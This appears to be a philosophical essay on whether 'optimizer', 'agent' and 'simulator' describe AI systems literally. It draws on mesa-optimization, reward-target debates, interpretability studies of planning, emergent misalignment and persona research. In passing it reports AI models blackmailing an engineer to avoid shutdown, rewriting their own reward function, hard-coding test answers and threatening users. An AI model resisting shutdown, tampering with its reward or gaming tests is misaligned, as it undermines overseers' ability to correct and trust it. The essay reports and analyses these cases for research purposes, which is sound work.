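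Stuart and Wilkenfeld (2022), in *Understanding Metaphorical Understanding (Literally)*, hold that many famous scientific metaphors are valuable less for how they describe the world than for how they make us think. A metaphor may give us a simpler or more accurate set of ideas, or make complicated information easier to handle.

According to *Figurative Language in Explanation*, the philosopher Mark Colyvan takes the opposite view, that a metaphor in an explanation only stands in for a literal explanation and must clearly identify it. By this standard Carnot's waterfall explained nothing in 1824, because neither he nor his readers could have given the correct literal explanation. It did explain something by Levy's standard, because engineers who followed the comparison could see why a steam engine needs a cold condenser as well as a hot boiler.

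Levy's position depends on what counts as understanding. An alchemist who linked Saturn with lead probably felt that he understood both, and someone who pictures minds as islands that join beneath the sea may feel the same about minds. If understanding means being able to predict new cases correctly, Carnot's readers gained some and the alchemist gained almost none. This definition makes Levy's view more plausible but also closer to Hempel's, since prediction is again the test.

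### Five questions to ask of a metaphor

A post by Nerlich (2020) presents a six-point test for metaphors about genes, which starts from the fact that a genome has effects only through how the body uses it. A test of this kind relies on what biologists already know about genes. For a subject that scientists understand less well, the authors discussed so far suggest five more general questions:

1. Which statements are carried over? This comes from Black, who wrote out the implicative complex of "Marriage is a zero-sum game" line by line. Gentner and Jeziorski's criteria help to check whether the statements match consistently, and Camp's account is a reason to ask what the metaphor leads people to overlook.
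2. Does the metaphor redescribe what is to be explained? This is Hesse's question. It is easy to pass, since alchemists redescribed silver as "leprous gold", so a yes does not count for much without a good answer to the next question.
3. Does it predict something a rival does not? Hesse asked for predictions in new terms, and Hempel objected to metaphors from which nobody can derive anything. James Thomson's prediction about ice is a clear success, because nothing else then known about freezing gave a reason to expect it.
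4. Has it been explicated? This is Boyd's question, and the answer depends on when one asks. Darwin's lack of an equation was no fault in a new theory, but it would be a bad sign if biologists still had none.
5. Does its central term pick out a causal kind? This also comes from Boyd, and Cummiskey's conditions make it stricter. It is usually the last question that anyone can answer. "Caloric" fails it, though Carnot's comparison does well on the other four. Engineers who wanted to know the limits of their engines lost little by this, while physicists who wanted to know what heat is had to start again.

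## Are "optimizer" and "agent" metaphors when applied to AI systems?

Researchers have given both "optimizer" and "agent" formal definitions, so the words may have become literal technical terms, as "particle" and "selection" did after scientists first used them as metaphors. Whether either word is a metaphor when applied to an AI system depends on the system and the definition used.

### Training is literally optimization

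In mathematics, to optimize is to look for the values that make some quantity as small or as large as possible. Training a language model does exactly this. Take a toy model with a single parameter θ, which can continue "The kettle began to" with only two tokens, "boil" or "sing". It gives "boil" the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

Suppose θ starts at 0, so p is 0.5, and the training text continues with "boil". The loss, −ln p, is 0.693. Its gradient is p − 1, or −0.5, so the loss falls as θ rises. With a step size of 1, gradient descent gives

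θ_new = 0 − 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5

The probability of "boil" is now 0.62 and the loss is 0.474. A second step brings them to 0.71 and 0.348. A real model has billions of parameters, and each update averages over many passages, but the procedure is the same.

A trained network is different from the procedure that trained it. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle very well, but it does not search for ways to do so. Its designer did the searching. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use this example to distinguish what a system was optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything.

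### When is a trained network an optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective function it explicitly represents. This definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so the quality of the system's results isn't enough to tell whether it is an optimizer.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training algorithm the base optimizer, and a trained network that fits its definition of an optimizer a mesa-optimizer. The base objective is the standard used to evaluate the network during training, and the mesa-objective is the standard the network uses to evaluate its own options.

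The source of the comparison is a search program that somebody wrote by hand, such as a chess program that lists possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the best one. Calling a trained network an optimizer carries over these statements:

- The network represents several possible outputs or plans.
- It compares them by some score.
- It applies the same score in situations that did not occur in training.
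- The score may differ from the loss or reward that trained it.
- More time to search should improve the results, as judged by that score.

People who study AI safety worry about this possible difference in scores. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a system to reach the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the system may skilfully navigate to the red objects. A network that had learned only habits would be more likely to move around ineffectively.

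Hubinger and colleagues dropped earlier writers' term "optimization daemons", which came from discussions of humans and evolution, because of its human connotations. They kept a comparison with evolution, which selects for reproductive success but produced humans who sometimes choose to have no children, and called it only "an evocative analogy". This is explication in Boyd's sense, but it is incomplete, because they say it is unclear whether a system must search in order to pursue a coherent objective, and they give no test for when a network represents its objective explicitly.

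### Does reward become the goal?

Many people have assumed that a system trained by reward will want reward. Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, objected to this in a 2022 essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. His argument is easiest to follow from the update rule of a simple method of reinforcement learning, known as a policy gradient:

θ_new = θ + ηR∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the network gave the action it took, R is the reward, and η is again the step size. Suppose a robot puts a piece of rubbish in the bin, an action it had given a probability of 0.2. If a single parameter controls this probability as in the kettle example, and η is 1, a reward of 1 raises the probability to 0.36. A reward of 0.5 raises it to 0.27, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged.

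So the reward determines how far the parameters move. The network need not receive it as an input, and it plays no part after training. According to Turner, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action. The robot saw rubbish and picked it up, so training strengthens the link between the two. He suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" implies something the learner enjoys and wants. In Black's terms, he is removing that implication from the implicative complex of a metaphor that came from animal training.

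Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. This definition is behavioural, so a system could meet it without any internal search.

Some argue against him that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce systems that aim at reward. He answers that evolution selected for genetic success without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always came with it, such as reaching the red object. His reply refutes the claim that training must produce reward optimizers, but it doesn't show that training won't produce them.

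Turner limited his essay to policy-gradient methods in which the system has no separate model of its environment. According to the online question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner allows for some exceptions, and suspects that the key factor is how much of its computation a system spends on search while it is running.

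Turner has also withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments, that a system would learn about reward too late in training for reward to become its main goal. But a language model reads about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins. In a follow-up essay, Turner says he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

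Language models often cheat on their tasks, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. Turner calls this specification gaming, which he distinguishes from seeking reward for its own sake. In an experiment he cites, Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step to rewrite its own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence about tampering but weak evidence about less blatant ways of seeking reward. Turner admits that nobody can yet reliably test why a model chose an action, because different motives can lead to the same behaviour.

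Turner's objection is compatible with the view that trained networks are optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues also insisted that a network's objective can differ from the one it was trained on. Like Turner, they reject the inference from "training optimized this network for reward" to "this network optimizes for reward", which uses "optimize" in two different senses.

### Looking for search inside networks

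Whether a network searches depends on its internal workings, and researchers have begun to answer the question for small networks. Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban from rewards, without a built-in model of the game. They counted the network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. They trained a probe to predict, for each square of the board, the direction, if any, in which a box would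 next leave that square.

The probes did much better when given the network's activity than when given the board alone, although each had only 160 adjustable values. The directions they read off usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before it moved.

A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried changing the network's plans. In 200 levels where the network could take either a short or a long path to the boxes, they added to its activity the patterns that the probes associated with the long path. When they did this in the last layer, the network took the long path 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns of similar size. In another 200 levels, they made it push a box along the longer of two routes 80.6 per cent of the time,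 compared with 4.1 per cent for random patterns. The box result is more convincing because the effect of the random patterns on the network's own path varied enormously.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network plans. It has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board, and 59 of them hold the plan. High activity at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box there will go right. The network extends routes a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. An obstacle produces negative activity that spreads back along a route and erases it. If two routes compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

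Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by wiping what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Wiping the 59 plan channels reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Wiping 37 randomly chosen plan channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference is not due only to the number of channels.

Researchers who studied a neural network that plans routes concluded that mesa-optimizers exist. The network does compare possible plans, but whether it explicitly represents an objective is less clear. In training, it lost 0.1 points for every step, so shorter solutions scored better. Yet the channels that store its plans do not record how long a route is. The network prefers short routes because they usually reach the target first, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. Part of its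 objective therefore lies in the timing of the search. On a strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective, the network is a borderline case. Calling it an "optimizer" is still informative, because it lets us predict, for example, that the network will do better with more time.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines the network on its own. The researchers altered the network's activity for one square at a time. Altering it for squares where pieces would land on later moves had an especially large effect on the network's choice of the current move.

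But a network may look ahead and still not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the same network favoured at each of its 15 layers and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the network played another. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, and 87.3 per cent of them involved a sacrifice. The late layers leaned toward safe moves, and when the researchers steered the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. "Optimizer" may describe a part of this network better than the whole. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, also find that the network reasons in parallel, unlike a program that examines one line of play after another.

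### Do language models search?

A language model produces one token at a time, but it may prepare for later tokens as it does so. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that suit it. They reject the weaker test of whether a probe can predict later words, because a model that always printed 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass it without planning.

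Researchers asked models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to anticipate the noun. Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it should, and the smallest two always chose "a". The researchers found features, or patterns of activity inside the models, that represent "accountant" before the article appears. Switching these off made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold often corrected the models that had failed.

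Writing a rhyming couplet requires planning over a longer distance, and an earlier Anthropic study found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represented "rabbit" before it wrote the second line, and this affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as evidence against the view that a next-token predictor can look only one token ahead.

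Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in the Qwen models. When they steered the larger ones toward a new rhyme, the second line ended with it about 40 per cent of the time, but the line's earlier words did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words did. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 openly available models, but *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that in two families of models only the largest member shows signs of planning at the line break. The studies agree more about the effect of model size than about how much planning there is, partly because they test for it differently.

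Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps a model can plan without writing anything down. They used graphs in which several chains of equal length start from the same point. The model sees the links and the end of one chain, and has to name the first step toward it. Because the chains look alike, it can do better than guessing only by tracing the links. A tiny network trained from scratch managed three steps, GPT-4o managed five after extra training, and GPT-5.4 managed seven when the prompt included examples. Models that had learned to write out their reasoning solved graphs that needed twenty steps.

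This limit depends on how the models learned. Small networks that other researchers trained on both easy and hard graphs planned at least 15 steps ahead without writing anything. Still, when language models reason at length, much of the search probably happens in the text. A model may write down three ways to fix a program, work out what is wrong with two and choose the third. "Optimizer" then describes the model together with its written reasoning, and people can read at least part of the search.

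### What makes something an agent?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described what he called the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and working out what it ought to do given those. A chess player can predict that a program will take her undefended queen without knowing anything about its code. Dennett thought there was no deeper fact about whether the program really wants to win, beyond how well such predictions work. On this view, "agent" literally describes anything we can predict well in this way.

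Anyone can attribute a goal to anything. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. Attributing this goal to the cap is useless, because it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from a physical description. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops Dennett's idea into a measure of how goal-directed a system is, based on how accurately one can predict its behavior by assuming it has a goal.

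*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment-based definition of an agent as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it means to with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are

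right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The cheese is on the right 70 per cent of the time, so the mouse should go right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 70 per cent of the time, a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would behave just like the real one before the change, but afterwards it would get the cheese only 30 per cent of the time. We therefore have to change where the cheese usually is, and watch which way each mouse goes, to tell the two apart.

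Whether a system is literally an agent can depend on where we draw its boundary. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would go on switching it as before. Because it doesn't adapt, the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning. The training process adapts, but the network it produces generally does not, because its parameters no longer change.

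Kenton and colleagues' test is harder to apply to language models. A language model's parameters are usually fixed during use too, but a user can describe a change in the prompt. A model that reads that the cheese has moved may well give different advice without any retraining. By this test, it would then adapt to changes described to it and perhaps not to others. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* criticises the test because its result also depends on how a researcher draws the causal diagram. Essentially the same mouse counts as an agent in a diagram with extra variables for how the ice and cheese behave, but not in one without them.

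Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, start from living things. They require three conditions for agency, which a bacterium swimming toward sugar satisfies:

- Individuality: the system produces and maintains itself, as a bacterium makes its own membrane.
- Normativity: its way of maintaining itself determines what is good or bad for it, so that sugar is good and poison is bad.
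- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings. A hospital patient benefits from what the nurse does, but the nurse is the one acting.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail the first two conditions, because people build and maintain them and choose the loss function that sets the standards for their output. Models meet the third only in part, because they respond to a prompt, although their own output can then influence what they do next. Barandiaran and Almendros prefer to call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" or a "library-that-talks". They cite Hesse to defend their use of metaphors, and say that metaphors can organise an inquiry before a more technical account is available.

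Their argument is sound if agency requires self-maintenance, but someone who thinks of the mind as information processing has no reason to accept that requirement. The requirement also makes a model's abilities irrelevant, since a system that ran a company for years would still not count as an agent if people kept its computers running. This definition is better suited to questions about what kind of being a model is than to questions about what it will do.

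### The engineers' agents

Engineers now use "agent" for a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as a command to run a program's tests. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. This continues until the model writes that it has finished or the loop reaches a limit. Barandiaran and Almendros list five things that engineers add to a language model to build an agent: longer memory, planning, checks on its own output, tools and interaction with other models. The word is established enough in the field to appear in titles such as *Agentic Large Language Models*.

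In this sense, "agent" is a literal term, and it is easy to check whether it applies. A chatbot without tools becomes an agent when somebody connects it to a web browser. The definition does not require the system to have aims of its own.

Older arguments about AI safety used "agent" in a more demanding sense. Kenton and colleagues summarise one from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, which holds that capable agents may seek resources and try to avoid being switched off, because both usually help an agent achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. The argument applies to systems that pursue a goal consistently. Concluding that a coding agent must resist being switched off because it is called an agent confuses this sense of the word with the engineering one. It is also a mistake to argue that the system cannot pursue a goal because it is only a model in a loop, since the engineering definition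 does not rule that out.

However, the loop does make the older arguments more relevant, because a model that runs commands receives the results and can respond to them, while a model that only answers questions rarely receives information about what its answers led to. If a command fails and the model tries another way to reach the same result, it is adapting to the effects of its actions, much as Kenton and colleagues require of an agent.

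*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) directly tests whether a language model pursues a goal. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids. Its performance varied with the difficulty of the grid but not with irrelevant changes to it, as one would expect of something trying to reach a goal. Objects that resembled a goal but were irrelevant to the task also influenced its path. Probes found a rough map inside the model of its own position and the goal's. This is moderate evidence of goal-directedness in one simple setting, where the researchers had told the model its goal. It does not show whether such a model has goals that last beyond its instructions.

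### The five questions applied

| Question | "Optimizer", said of a trained network | "Agent", said of a model with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Which statements are carried over? | It compares options by a score, and keeps to that score in new situations | For Kenton and colleagues, that it adapts; for Barandiaran and Almendros, that it maintains itself; for engineers, only that it uses tools in a loop |
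| Does it redescribe what is to be explained? | Yes, a move becomes the result of a comparison between plans | Yes in the older senses, where outputs become steps toward an end; hardly at all in the engineers' sense |
| Does it predict something a rival does not? | Yes, that extra time helps and that changing the plan changes the move | Yes in the older senses, that the system will find another way when its first attempt fails |
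| Has it been explicated? | Largely, apart from "explicitly represented" | Several times, with conflicting results |
| Does its central term pick out a causal kind? | Probably for the Sokoban networks; uncertain for language models | Uncertain for systems that pursue goals; the engineers' term picks out a way of building software |

"Optimizer" does better on these questions because its defenders mostly share one definition. Calling a trained network an optimizer is now a literal hypothesis, which can be true of some networks and false of others. The rival hypothesis is that the network has learned a large set of heuristics. The chess results suggest that both can be true of the same network. If so, researchers will have to say which parts of the network search, and when that search determines the output rather than the heuristics.

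"Agent" is ambiguous in the way Boyd thought "memory store" was, and the remedy is the same. Separate terms, such as "tool-using", "goal-directed" and "self-maintaining", would let people ask which of these properties a system has. Until such terms catch on, "agent" will often still work as a metaphor. Readers who don't know the engineers' definition and learn that an agent deleted a customer's files will rely on what they know about people, and ask why it wanted to delete them.

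## What does calling a language model a simulator explain?

On the simulator view, any wants in an AI agent belong to a character in the text that its language model produces. People who ask why an agent wanted to delete a customer's files assume instead that the wants belong to the model. The pseudonymous writer Janus proposed the simulator view in the essay "Simulators" in September 2022, and *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed it into an account of chatbots.

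Earlier writers on AI safety had sorted possible AI systems into a few types, which the blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates with global warming. An agent would act to stop global warming without further instructions. A genie would carry out one order, such as sending an angry letter to the coal industry, and then wait for the next. An oracle would only answer questions about how to stop global warming. Janus argued that the language models of 2022 were none of these, because their developers had trained them only to predict text. Text describes people who pursue goals, follow orders and answer questions, along with many other people and subjects, and a model that predicts text well can continue a passage about any of them.

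Janus called the model a simulator and the things that appear in its text simulacra, meaning likenesses. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern both the student who passes an exam and the student who fails it. We attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws. Likewise, the same model can continue one transcript in which an expert answers correctly and another in which a beginner gets everything wrong.

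### How far the comparison with physical simulation holds

A program that simulates the solar system starts with the positions and velocities of the planets. It applies the law of gravity to work out where they will be a short time later, records the result and repeats the calculation. If s is the state of the planets and F is the rule, each step is

s_next = F(s)

A language model also applies one rule again and again. If w₁, …, wₙ are the tokens so far, each step is

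wₙ₊₁ is drawn from P(w | w₁, …, wₙ)

Several statements about physical simulations carry over to language models:

- The rule stays the same while the things it governs change.
- A different starting point leads to a different outcome, so people can change what a model produces by changing the prompt.
- One simulation can contain things that work against each other, as a story may contain a detective and a thief.
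- The rule applies to cases nobody has observed. An astronomer can compute the orbit of an imaginary planet, and a model can continue a conversation between two people who never met.

Other statements about simulators do not carry over to language models. Programmers write the law of gravity into a program that simulates the solar system, but nobody wrote down the rules by which a language model continues text. Training set the model's parameters, and researchers are still trying to work out what those parameters do.

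Astronomers can also check a simulation of Jupiter against the planet itself, but a character who first appears in a model's output has no original to check against. In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, Milička (2024) concludes that producing such a character is not really simulation, and borrows the term "possible worlds" from literary theory instead.

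A simulator of the planets can compute their motion from their masses, positions and velocities, but a language model has to predict text from a page that omits most of what its writer knew. For example, the writer of the line "8633 = 89 × 97" may have picked the two primes first and multiplied them, whereas a model given only "8633 =" has to find the factors, which is harder. Some critics therefore object that predicting text is a different task from imitating its writers, and can require more ability than they had.

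The simulator view does not require a model to contain a small working copy of the writer, the way the solar system program has a set of numbers for each planet, though the word "simulator" can also suggest this. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is more like an improviser than like an actor who has studied one part and sticks to it, as "role-play" suggests. The conversation so far usually fits many characters, and the model's probabilities reflect all of them. The researchers call this a superposition of characters. The term comes from quantum physics, but they use it to mean only a probability distribution.

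Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object, say a spoon, and answers questions about it. A chatbot told to think of an object need not settle on one. It can still play by keeping its answers consistent with each other.

Suppose the chatbot has answered that the object is not alive, is smaller than a shoebox, is made of metal and belongs in a kitchen. Spoons, forks, whisks and tin openers still fit. When the player gives up and asks what the object was, the model might give them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program then draws one.

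Many chatbots let the user generate the last reply again, which makes it possible to test this account. The chance that two draws name the same object is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

In seven games out of ten, the second answer would differ from the first, though both would fit everything the chatbot had said. A player who had chosen a spoon at the start would say "spoon" both times.

This is good evidence that the conversation did not fix the object, but something inside the model may still have favoured one. If the model gave "spoon" a probability of 0.99, it would name a spoon both times in 98 per cent of games, and users could hardly tell it from a person who had chosen an object. Hanna and Ameisen found that some models represent a word before they produce it, so a model could favour an object early on.

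Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could also write the object down in hidden notes. Models that reason in writing before they reply can do this, as long as the notes stay in their input. Newer models can also do more without notes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. The more work a model does internally, the less of what it is doing appears in the text.

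### How text changes the mixture of characters

Characters can be treated in the same way as the objects in the game. Suppose that a model is continuing a conversation in which someone is selling a car. Given the opening lines, the seller is honest with probability 0.9 and deceptive with probability 0.1. The seller then says that the car has never needed a repair. A deceptive seller would say this with probability 0.4 and an honest one with probability 0.1, so the remark is four times likelier from the deceptive seller. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the seller is deceptive becomes

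(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.13 ≈ 0.31

A second remark of the same strength would raise it to 0.64. The first remark also makes another like it more likely. The model should give a claim of this kind a probability of 0.13 before the first remark and about 0.19 after it. A model that predicts text well should produce probabilities close to these, whether or not it works through Bayes' theorem.

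The same arithmetic suggests that a lapse may be hard to undo. If a deceptive seller lies in one statement out of ten, and an honest seller says something false once in a hundred, a single falsehood multiplies the odds of deception by ten. Each true statement divides those odds by only 1.1, because deceptive sellers also tell the truth most of the time, so it would take 25 true statements to cancel one false one.

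Users can therefore shift a chatbot from one character to another, sometimes without meaning to. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that it had threatened them or declared love for them. Shanahan and colleagues explain that a model's training data is full of familiar plots, including love triangles and computers that turn on their makers. As a conversation comes to resemble one of these plots, the character who belongs in that plot becomes more probable.

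### Whose beliefs and goals?

On the simulator view, the question "Does it believe this?" is about the character the model plays. Shanahan and colleagues say that we can use ordinary words such as "believes" and "wants" for that character, and that the underlying model has no beliefs or goals of its own. This lets people take Dennett's intentional stance toward the character without taking it toward the model.

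The distinction helps them sort false statements into three groups. The first is like an honest mistake. A chatbot whose training data ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and that cannot look up recent news, may say that France are the champions, as a knowledgeable person would have said in 2018. In the second group, the chatbot makes things up, and in the third, it plays a character who lies.

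These differ in ways a user can test. If the user generates the answer several times, an invented answer will vary a lot, while an honest mistake will stay much the same. A lie may stay the same too, but it should depend on the listener. Suppose one buyer knows only a car's mileage and another knows only its age. A dishonest dealer will mislead the first about the age and the second about the mileage. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can detect the deception.

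Janus thought it no more natural to say that the model itself has a goal, such as predicting text as well as possible, than to say that physics cares about following its own laws. A system with that goal would try to make its text easier to predict. But during pretraining, when a model learns to predict existing documents, the next token always comes from the document, whatever the model predicts. Training therefore never rewards the model for making the text easier to predict.

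The argument holds for pretraining but not for reinforcement learning, where the updates depend on text that the model wrote itself. Shanahan and colleagues limited their account mainly to models without this further training and warned that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down afterwards. Nearly all the chatbots people use have had this training.

Whether a system is playing a part also matters less once it can act. Shanahan and colleagues remark that someone who had sent money to a swindler would take little comfort in learning that the swindler was only a role the system was playing.

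Milička thinks that researchers should reword their findings accordingly. "Language models can do this" should mean that someone has found a character that can do it, and "language models cannot" should mean that nobody has found one yet. A model may fail a test when playing a small child but pass it when playing an expert. This advice is useful, but taken strictly, it means that no test could show that a model lacks an ability. Milička does allow for limits that every character shares. For example, many models receive words as chunks rather than letters, so all their characters have trouble counting letters.

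### Evidence from narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about violence or politics. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions. Its answers included the claim that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

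On the simulator view, the model misbehaved broadly because its training made a malicious character more likely. Someone who secretly puts flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways. A control experiment supports this explanation. When the user in the examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class, the same kind of code did not produce the broad misbehaviour. A helpful teacher would also write such code on request, so those examples are weak evidence of a malicious character. The view also fits the fact that the trained model still gave acceptable answers most of the time, as one would expect from a mixture of characters.

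A rival explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that training might strengthen a general tendency to do harm because this takes a smaller change to the parameters than learning to do harm only in code. Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined the internal activity of models that had gone wrong in this way and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a model misbehave and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour, while further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. These results favour the explanation by characters, though the feature could also represent something less than a whole character, such as a hostile tone.

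In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the simulator view to finished chatbots. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users talk to something roughly like a character in a story the model is writing. They survey evidence from models' behaviour, models' internal activity and how training generalizes. They recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology in human terms, but are unsure how complete their account is.

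Good behaviour trained in one situation often does not spread to others. Lindsey, who also worked on the persona selection model, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If training selected a whole character, developers could expect good behaviour to spread as easily as bad behaviour did in Betley's experiment.

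Anthropic had found that its models sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists temptations very similar to those in the tests. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But training on cases close to the tests did little to improve behaviour in broader audits.

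In a different set of examples, a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These examples did as well on the tests with about 1/28 as much text, and did better in the audits.

The car seller's arithmetic may explain the results. Many sorts of character would refuse to blackmail someone in a given scene, including one that suspects a test, so a refusal is weak evidence about character. A careful explanation of why blackmail is wrong is stronger evidence. But this account came after the results, and the same theory could have fit the opposite outcome. A developer could not have used it beforehand to calculate how far the effects of either kind of training would spread.

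### When descriptions change what they describe

Boyd could assume that scientists' words don't affect most of the causes they describe. Air carries sound in the same way whether or not physicists call sound a wave. But descriptions of AI systems end up in the documents that developers use to train the next systems.

Kutasov and colleagues think this helps explain the blackmail. In their view, the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The simulator view predicts this, since the name helps indicate which character is speaking.

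They then trained the model on new descriptions, which were AI-generated documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. These results show that descriptions can change a model's conduct, but they are weaker evidence that science fiction caused the original problem, because training can reduce a problem without reversing its cause.

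A prediction about AI may therefore come true because people published it, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can come true because it makes depositors withdraw their money. Suppose many articles say AI models resist being shut down, and later models, trained on those articles, resist more. Boyd treated successful prediction as evidence of truth, but this success would not show that the articles were right about the models that existed at the time.

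In this respect, AI systems are like the kinds of people for which Hacking's objection to Boyd was most serious. Boyd could reply that a term can refer to something that its own use helps to shape, and that the articles are among the causes researchers must study. This reply preserves the claim that the term refers, but if the articles are among the causes, the evidence is harder to interpret. Researchers can sometimes avoid this difficulty by choosing a model trained on older text, as Kutasov and colleagues did when they used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its blackmail tests.

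The simulator view is itself one of these descriptions. Milička reports that the default character of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus readily picks a new role, usually a nonhuman one, after someone explains Janus's theory to it and tells it that it is a product of the model and could be someone else.

### How good an explanation is it?

The simulator view gets a mixed result on the five questions for judging a metaphor. We can list what it carries over from physical simulation, and it clearly redescribes what we want to explain. "The model lied" becomes "the model continued the text of a character who lies". This also helps explain how one network can sound kind in one conversation and cruel in the next.

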